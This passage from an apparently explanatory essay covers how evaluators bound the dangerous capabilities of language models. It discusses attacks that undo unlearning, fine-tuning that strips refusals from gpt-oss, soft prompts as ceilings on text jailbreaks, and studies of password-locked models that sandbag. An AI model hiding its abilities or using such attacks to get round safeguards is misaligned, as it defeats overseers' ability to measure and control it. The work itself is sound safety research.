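Part of the gain may also not be recovered knowledge. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), a prefix optimized on seven questions with the same method raised a base model's accuracy on the whole test from 39.9% to 53.8%. The paper concludes that the prefix put new knowledge into the model. But seven questions contain few clues to more than 1,200 others, so the prefix may instead have helped the model choose between the answer options. Che and colleagues' best text attack likewise raised the score of their original Llama model, before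 any unlearning, from 70% to 75%.

Text attacks did worse on most of the models that Che and colleagues put through unlearning. The table shows WMDP-Bio accuracy for four of their eight unlearning methods, after unlearning and after the most successful attack of each type. The last column covers attacks on embeddings, internal states and weights.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best of five text attacks | Best attack using the weights |
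|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

TAR resisted the attacks best, but it damaged the model so badly that the model had trouble writing fluently. For the other seven methods, the best attack using the weights added 31 to 47 points, while the best text attack added 1 to 14.

Text prompts may be able to recover more than the text column shows. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) reports that padding the questions with Hindi text raised the score of a Zephyr-7B model treated with ELM to 57.3%, compared with 66.5% before unlearning. On Llama, five attacks against the same unlearning method, some using thousands of passes, reached at most 38%. The models differ, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a simple trick that nobody tried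 could well explain much of the difference.

More recent work supports the same conclusion for people who hold the weights. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning and other changes to the weights often restored unlearned models to nearly their original accuracy. Fine-tuning on cybersecurity material also restored knowledge of biology, and fine-tuning on biology material restored knowledge of cybersecurity, so the training text can't have supplied all of the recovered facts. In models that handle images as well as text, *POPS* (2026) compared GCG with a method that combines optimized prompts with perturbations to the model's parameters. GCG had a recovery rate of 48%, and the combined method had a rate of 82%.

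A developer therefore can't rely on current unlearning methods to make a model safe to publish. Soft prompts helped expose the problem, but a short fine-tuning run on ten harmless passages shows it more clearly.

### Testing for the worst case before release

Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call this malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an adversary with strong technical skills and a computing budget of several million dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train it further. They worked in four steps:

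1. Remove the refusals with reinforcement learning that rewards the model for complying with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero.
2. Train the model on biology tasks while it uses a web browser. The data included public test questions, material made with specialists, and laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors for it to find.
3. Separately, train it in a computer terminal on 264 hacking puzzles from security competitions, and block websites that contain the solutions.
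4. Compare the results with other open models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model at that level could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat.

On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the training, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. It was still worse than experts at finding errors in protocols, and it beat o3 on only one of the four main biology tests, by one point. Training on hacking barely helped. The gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error, and the model completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints.

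OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach the High level. Another factor in favour of release was that, on most biology tests, at least one existing open model already scored about as well. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on that comparison alone, because a series of releases could each add a little capability and together reach a dangerous level. They also acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools simple, so even this expensive test gives only a lower bound on the model's capabilities.

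None of the elicitation methods they describe is a soft prompt. Besides reinforcement learning, they tried training on successful solutions, sampling several next steps and letting the model choose one, repeating whole attempts, and taking the majority answer. A soft prompt would probably have added little, because most of the improvement in biology came from ending refusals and from browsing. A soft prompt might also have ended the refusals, but it is a poor substitute for extensive training with a browser.

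Thinking Machines Lab, an American developer, ran a similar study in 2026 before releasing its open model Inkling. The lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes its own safety tests, early access for four outside organizations, and a fine-tuning study of worst-case abilities. NVIDIA's page on the model adds that the tests included versions with refusals suppressed. The lab concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. Neither summary of the tests mentions soft prompts.

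The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran a different kind of test on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published the results four days before the deadline for releasing its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps. CAISI had tested DeepSeek V4 in April and placed it about eight months behind the leading US models overall, as Digital Watch reported in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

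The Kimi assessment mentions neither fine-tuning nor soft prompts. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so refusals probably didn't lower its score much. But someone with the weights could train it on similar networks, so the 17 steps are a lower bound on what that person could get from it. Fine-tuning added little to gpt-oss's hacking ability, but that is weak evidence about Kimi, a different and much newer model.

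Soft prompts could still help check the fine-tuning in these studies. A training run can fail because of poor data or settings, and the evaluators may not notice. If the model completes 70 tasks with a soft prompt but only 55 after fine-tuning, the fine-tuning has failed to bring out something the original weights can do. The evaluators should treat 70 as a lower bound on the model's capability and repeat the fine-tuning.

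## Using a soft-prompt score as an upper bound on text users

Suppose the developer of the chat website builds a second model, and the best soft prompt the evaluators find completes only 40 of the 100 tasks. The threshold is still 60. A soft prompt can reproduce any text prompt of its own length, so the best possible soft prompt would score at least as high as any text prompt of that length. But the evaluators may not have found the best possible soft prompt, so their result doesn't prove that no visitor could complete more than 40 tasks by typing.

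### The inequality

Let $S_n$ be the highest score that any soft prompt of $n$ vectors can reach, and $T_n$ the highest score that any text prompt of $n$ tokens can reach in the same position. The embeddings of a text prompt are themselves $n$ vectors, so every text prompt is also one of the soft prompts that compete for the score $S_n$. Therefore

$$S_n=\sup_{P\in\mathbb{R}^{n\times d}} s(P)\ \ge\ \max_{u\in\mathcal V^{n}} s(u)=T_n .$$

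This holds for every model and every task, as long as both prompts have the same surrounding text, sampling settings and number of calls.

Let $\hat s$ be the score of the soft prompt that training found. Apart from luck in the choice of tasks, $\hat s$ can't exceed $S_n$. Since $\hat s$ and $T_n$ both lie at or below $S_n$, the inequality doesn't show which is higher.

Evaluators can get a slightly stronger guarantee by starting the training from the embeddings of their best text prompt and keeping whichever version scores best along the way. The soft prompt then can't score below that text prompt on the tasks used to pick the version. The guarantee covers only text prompts the evaluators already have, but they were worried about prompts that nobody has found yet.

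The inequality also assumes one prompt for all tasks. A user can write a different prompt for each, and over $m$ tasks

$$\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_{u} s_j(u)\ \ge\ \max_{u}\ \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}s_j(u),$$

where $s_j(u)$ is the score of prompt $u$ on task $j$. If one prompt solves only the first of two tasks and another solves only the second, either prompt scores 50%, but a user who switches between them scores 100%. A single soft prompt bounds only the right-hand side. Training a separate soft prompt for each task wouldn't give a useful bound on the left-hand side, because a few vectors can simply store the answer to one task.

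### Why the measured score can be too low

Training often stops short of the best soft prompt. With a 16-vector soft prompt, Nordby's 410-million-parameter model learned to repeat a nine-token string (loss 0.557) better than a five-token one (loss 1.40). Nordby attributes the poor five-token results to unstable training. When a smaller model had to predict text with one token skipped, the loss was 8.31 with 64 vectors and 7.56 with 16, although the best 64-vector prompt is unlikely to be worse than the best 16-vector one. Such failures can let text outperform a soft prompt of the same length, as in the German-language test, where one model did 27 points better with a text suffix than with a soft one.

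The second problem is that a soft prompt of twenty vectors only bounds text prompts of twenty tokens, while the website accepts 50,000. At the 4,900 usable bits per vector that Kuratov and colleagues measured, twenty vectors hold about 98,000 bits, as much as 5,800 arbitrary tokens. A full-length text prompt can hold nearly nine times that. For the bound to cover full-length prompts, the evaluators would have to train 50,000 vectors, or about 205 million numbers for a model of Llama 3's width. With only 200 worked examples, such a soft prompt would probably memorize them. A compromise that needs less training is to keep the best long text prompt in place and train twenty vectors next to it.

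Tools, long reasoning and conversations of many turns cause a third problem. While a model reasons, it picks one token after another, and a small change to the soft prompt either changes a pick or leaves it alone. There is no slope to follow through such a choice, or through a web search or a compiler. Engineers therefore usually train on finished solutions, raising the probability of each token in a transcript that someone else wrote. The soft prompt then gets no practice at recovering from the model's own mistakes. Reinforcement learning avoids this by using the model's own attempts $y$ and a reward $R$:

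$$\nabla_P\,\mathbb E[R]=\mathbb E\big[R\;\nabla_P\log\Pr\nolimits_\theta(y\mid P,x)\big].$$

If an attempt earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, failed attempts contribute nothing to this estimate. If a model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, each with thousands of tokens and several tool calls, the optimizer has very little to learn from.

Nordby's grid task avoided this problem by giving the network that generates the soft prompt the number of wasted and invalid moves in each recorded route, so the network could learn from both good and bad routes. An evaluator can then request a route with no wasted or invalid moves. This method still needs some recordings of good attempts, which may not exist for a hazardous task that the model rarely completes.

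In the case of the developer's second model, the failure could look like this:

| Prompt | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Soft prompt at release, 20 vectors | 40 |
| Text prompt that a user posts six months later, 12,000 tokens | 63 |
| Best 20-vector soft prompt after much longer training | 51 |
| Soft prompt of 12,000 vectors, started from the user's text | 66 |

The user's text scores 63, which is 23 points above the original soft prompt and over the threshold. Training the soft prompt for longer would have raised its score by 11 points, but there was no guarantee that any soft prompt of twenty vectors could reach 63. A soft prompt as long as the text scores 66, so the upper bound holds when the lengths are equal.

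### The argument for testing with more access than users have

The inequality doesn't guarantee that a measured soft-prompt score is an upper bound, so any case for using it as one must be empirical. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that white-box tests are better at finding problems, even in a system that users will reach only through its inputs and outputs. Gradients make the search more efficient. Some failures may also be easier to find by changing a model's internal states, because the model represents concepts more abstractly there than in its input. If a strong attack of this kind fails, an ordinary input is less likely to succeed.

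Their evidence that resistance to such attacks carries over to ordinary inputs came from image-recognition models, whose inputs are already continuous. Text is discrete, so the comparison needed testing on language models.

Che and colleagues supplied such a test with the unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They saved eight checkpoints from each of eight unlearning methods and added one public model, which made 65. They attacked each model with five kinds of text:

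- two searches guided by gradients, GCG and AutoPrompt;
- BEAST, a search guided by how probable the model finds the text;
- PAIR, in which a language model writes and revises the prompt;
- a handwritten preface claiming that the questions came from a verified answer key.

The other six attacks tampered with the model. One changed embeddings, one changed the states at the fifth layer, and one removed 15% of the weights. The remaining three fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text or biology papers. Each attack had to use the same change for every question, so it couldn't succeed by forcing one particular answer.

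Che and colleagues class the embedding attack as tampering with internal states, although a soft prompt also enters the model as embeddings. It is the closest of the eleven attacks to a soft prompt, but it could move the embeddings of its fixed opening line only a limited distance. It therefore couldn't reach the embeddings of many other texts, so the inequality doesn't apply to it, even in principle.

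Che and colleagues measured how much each attack raised accuracy on WMDP-Bio, the test of hazardous biology. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning raised accuracy at least as much as the best of the five text attacks. Che and colleagues don't present the embedding attack as an upper bound on the text attacks, but its success correlated with theirs, so it helped to predict how vulnerable a model was.

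They also tested whether tampering attacks help predict the worst text attack. With three attacks as predictors, the best prediction from text attacks alone explained 77% of the variation on unlearning methods left out of the fitting. Including tampering attacks raised this to 82%. The three predictors with the smallest error were BEAST, PAIR and the embedding attack. Tampering attacks did not consistently help predict the average text attack.

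### How far that evidence goes

The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder check with a text attack that it kept secret from most of the team. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models. The correlations were weaker than before, but those for weight removal and for fine-tuning on Wikipedia text held up best.

Results also carried over poorly to another test. The institute has its own questions on hazardous biology, and scores on them correlated with WMDP-Bio scores at 0.64. Che and colleagues subtracted what WMDP-Bio scores already predicted and found that most of the tampering attacks explained little of the rest. An evaluator who wants a ceiling for one hazardous task should therefore run the white-box attack on that task rather than rely on the result of a similar test.

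The figure of 64 out of 65 also overstates the evidence. The models all descend from one Llama model and include groups of eight checkpoints from one training run. The five text attacks' success rates correlated with each other at 0.78 to 0.97, so the best of five was not much like the best of five independent searches. The team also tried text attacks that used very many examples or other languages, but dropped both kinds because they consistently failed.

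The result was reversed on the original Llama model, which had not undergone unlearning. The best text attack reached 75% accuracy, while the best tampering attack reached only 71%. This is a small difference on one model. But unlearning hides knowledge that a little fine-tuning can bring back, and an ordinary model may have no such hidden knowledge, so white-box scores may be a less reliable upper bound for ordinary models.

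The upper bound is also less reliable for multi-turn conversations. Che and colleagues repeated the study on nine models, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests, and measured how often they complied. Fine-tuning again beat the best of five text attacks on eight of the nine models. It did not generally beat Cascade, a commercial multi-turn text attack, although success with the two was correlated.

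Che and colleagues compare their approach to engineering, where a building has to withstand several times the expected load. In the 2025 talk *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, Casper goes further and suggests that resistance to fine-tuning on a few examples could support a safety case for a closed model. The engineering margin works because engineers measure load and strength in the same units and know roughly how heavy the load can get. White-box testing makes an upper bound more plausible, but evaluators still can't measure how strong future text prompts will be.

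### A contest between fine-tuning and soft prompts

Nordby has proposed a more direct test of soft prompts. One team fine-tunes a model to show a behaviour only on some inputs, and a second team tries to elicit it with soft prompts. If fine-tuning can create behaviours that no soft prompt elicits, soft prompts are a poor tool for dangerous-capability tests. If sets of large, carefully tuned soft prompts always elicit them, a failed soft-prompt search becomes more reassuring.

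The inequality makes the results of such a contest easier to interpret. If the first team plants a nine-token trigger and the second trains at least nine vectors in the same position, a working soft prompt must exist, so a failure means the optimizer didn't find it. If the trigger has 500 tokens and the soft prompt only twenty vectors, a failure could also mean that the soft prompt is too short. Evaluators could measure these two problems separately by varying the trigger's length.

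Studies of models that hide abilities have already made similar comparisons between other elicitation methods. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 benchmark by Hofstätter and colleagues, found that prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden abilities, but adding a steering vector could not. Only fine-tuning worked for writing code. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* later found that a different form of steering could work. Its method measures where the model's state lies along the direction that separates honest from poor answers, and sets it to the honest value instead of adding a fixed amount. On eleven password-locked models, this recovered 94% to 101% of the lost accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

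In one of these models, accuracy stayed at the locked level until the state had moved about 60% of the way to its honest value, then rose sharply. A lock like this could stall a soft-prompt optimizer, because accuracy might barely improve until the state had moved most of that distance. The method failed on "circuit-broken" models, whose training makes them scramble their internal states again each time they process a protected topic.

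Niyigaba and colleagues compared several methods on Mistral models with these two kinds of lock. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the base and chat versions of each.

| Method | Password, base | Password, chat | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Writing the start of the model's reply | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
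| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Training corrections to selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

An evaluator who used the score from fine-tuning all weights as the first model's ceiling would have set it at 28%, but a user could have reached 58% by pasting in five examples. Fine-tuning could probably have scored higher, since its results on that model varied by about 17 points between runs. Which method scores higher also depends on the model. When the team merely instructed models to do badly on a general-knowledge test, five examples brought Qwen3-32B to 73%, compared with 64% for full fine-tuning, but brought Mistral-24B to only 16%, compared with 68%.

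Fine-tuning did better in the UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, where one team built five models and another tried to find the ones that were hiding abilities. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, had 70 billion parameters but imitated a model with 8 billion unless they received a password. Prompting was unreliable. Cedar gained less from it than some models that weren't hiding abilities. Those models sometimes improved even when the prompt was an unrelated Bible verse. Fine-tuning on one correct solution brought out the full ability of both Cedar and Oak. The results are less certain with weaker training data. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on a few good solutions often brings out a model's hidden abilities, and that reinforcement learning is somewhat less reliable when evaluators can only judge the answers.

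Oak also shows how an upper bound can be too high. It hid its ability on hacking puzzles, and its password was a two-space indent in the list of tools instead of the usual four. Ordinary prompting raised its score by 8 points, the password by 13 and fine-tuning by about 35. At least some of the gap of about 22 points between fine-tuning and the password may be ability that the training added or improved. In noughts and crosses, fine-tuning raised most models' scores to nearly 100%, including those of models that had never hidden any ability. The opponent always played the same moves, so a model could win by copying the game in its one training example.

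### The cost of a wrong ceiling

An upper bound that is too high leads to needless restrictions, and one that is too low can lead to a harmful release. Repeated false alarms may also lead people to ignore a real one.

Let $P$ again stand for the probability that users reach the threshold, $h$ for the cost if the developer opens the service and they do, and $r$ for the cost of restricting it when they wouldn't have. Restricting is cheaper on average when

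$$P\,h>(1-P)\,r,\qquad\text{that is, when}\quad P>\frac{r}{r+h}.$$

If the harm is 19 times as bad as a needless restriction, the limit is 5%. If it is 99 times as bad, the limit is 1%. The website's developer chose these two limits. A ceiling below the threshold is a reason to lower $P$, but a ceiling above it is only weak evidence about $P$, because it may be far above what text prompts can achieve. For example, a score of 100 out of 100 is always a correct ceiling, but it doesn't help with the decision.

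The same search can raise false alarms and miss hidden abilities. After 160 hours of work with prompts and internal probes, the searching team in the UK institute's game suspected all three harmless models. It also wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was hiding abilities on several tests. The rules rewarded confident verdicts, so the team may have been less sure than it sounded.

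Evaluators can use results from earlier models to set a safety margin. For each model, they would compare the highest white-box score at release with the best text score known a year later. Suppose that, across twelve past models, the text score exceeded the white-box score by at most 6 points. Evaluators could then add 6 points to a new model's white-box score to get a ceiling for text. If the new model is comparable to the old ones, the chance that text will exceed this ceiling within a year is at most 1 in 13, or about 8%. A new kind of model or a much longer prompt limit would make the earlier results a poor guide.

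### What rules and developers' policies ask for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, contains one of the more detailed requirements on elicitation. The Act's rules for these models took effect on August 2, 2025, with enforcement to follow a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

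According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and minimize both underestimation of the model's capabilities and deception by the model. Their methods must also match the abilities of potential misusers and the developer's expected use of the model. Examples include fine-tuning, prompt engineering, tools and more computing time per answer. The Code itself acknowledges that finding the most effective safety methods is an evolving challenge.

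For a text-only service, minimising underestimation can call for soft prompts and fine-tuning, while matching the expected use calls for a thorough text search. A developer can meet both demands by running all three and reporting the results separately. If the weights might leak, the potential misusers include people who can fine-tune the model, and the white-box score then applies to them directly.

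Developers' policies prioritize not underestimating a model's capabilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the independent evaluation organization METR, lists full elicitation as a shared element. A sample framework from METR (2025), based partly on the EU Code, calls for state-of-the-art elicitation and appropriate safety margins. These margins could reasonably include the measured amount by which text prompts have exceeded earlier white-box scores.

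Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches its High capability level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. Treating a soft-prompt score as the capability of a text-only service could therefore delay a release that the text score alone would allow. In May, OpenAI (2026) added a *Frontier Governance Framework* that explains how its practices fit the EU Code and a California law, but kept the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation. By August the company was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), and had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it worked on stronger safeguards.

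### A figure for each kind of access

Casper and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing what access the auditors had and which methods they used. The same is true of a score. For the original website model, the evaluators could publish this statement:

The hazardous-skill test used 100 new tasks and a threshold of 60. The highest scores found were 49 with text prompts, 70 with a soft prompt and 72 with a fine-tuned copy of the model, and each is a lower bound for people with that access. The text search used model rewriting and token replacement over 3.4 million model runs, with prompts of up to 50,000 tokens and one call per task. It found 19 of 20 planted passwords, and the estimated probability that a text prompt scoring 60 or more exists is 5%, starting from a prior of 50%. The soft prompt had 20 vectors and was the best of five training runs on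 200 worked examples. The fine-tuned copy's score applies both to fine-tuning through the service and to public weights. The precautionary ceiling for text users over the next year is 78, which is the highest white-box score plus a margin of 6 points based on twelve earlier models. This ceiling is an estimate, not a guarantee, and because it is above the threshold, it does not by itself justify opening the website. That decision rests on the text search, the access controls and the security of the weights. A new model version, picture uploads or a longer prompt limit will require new tests.
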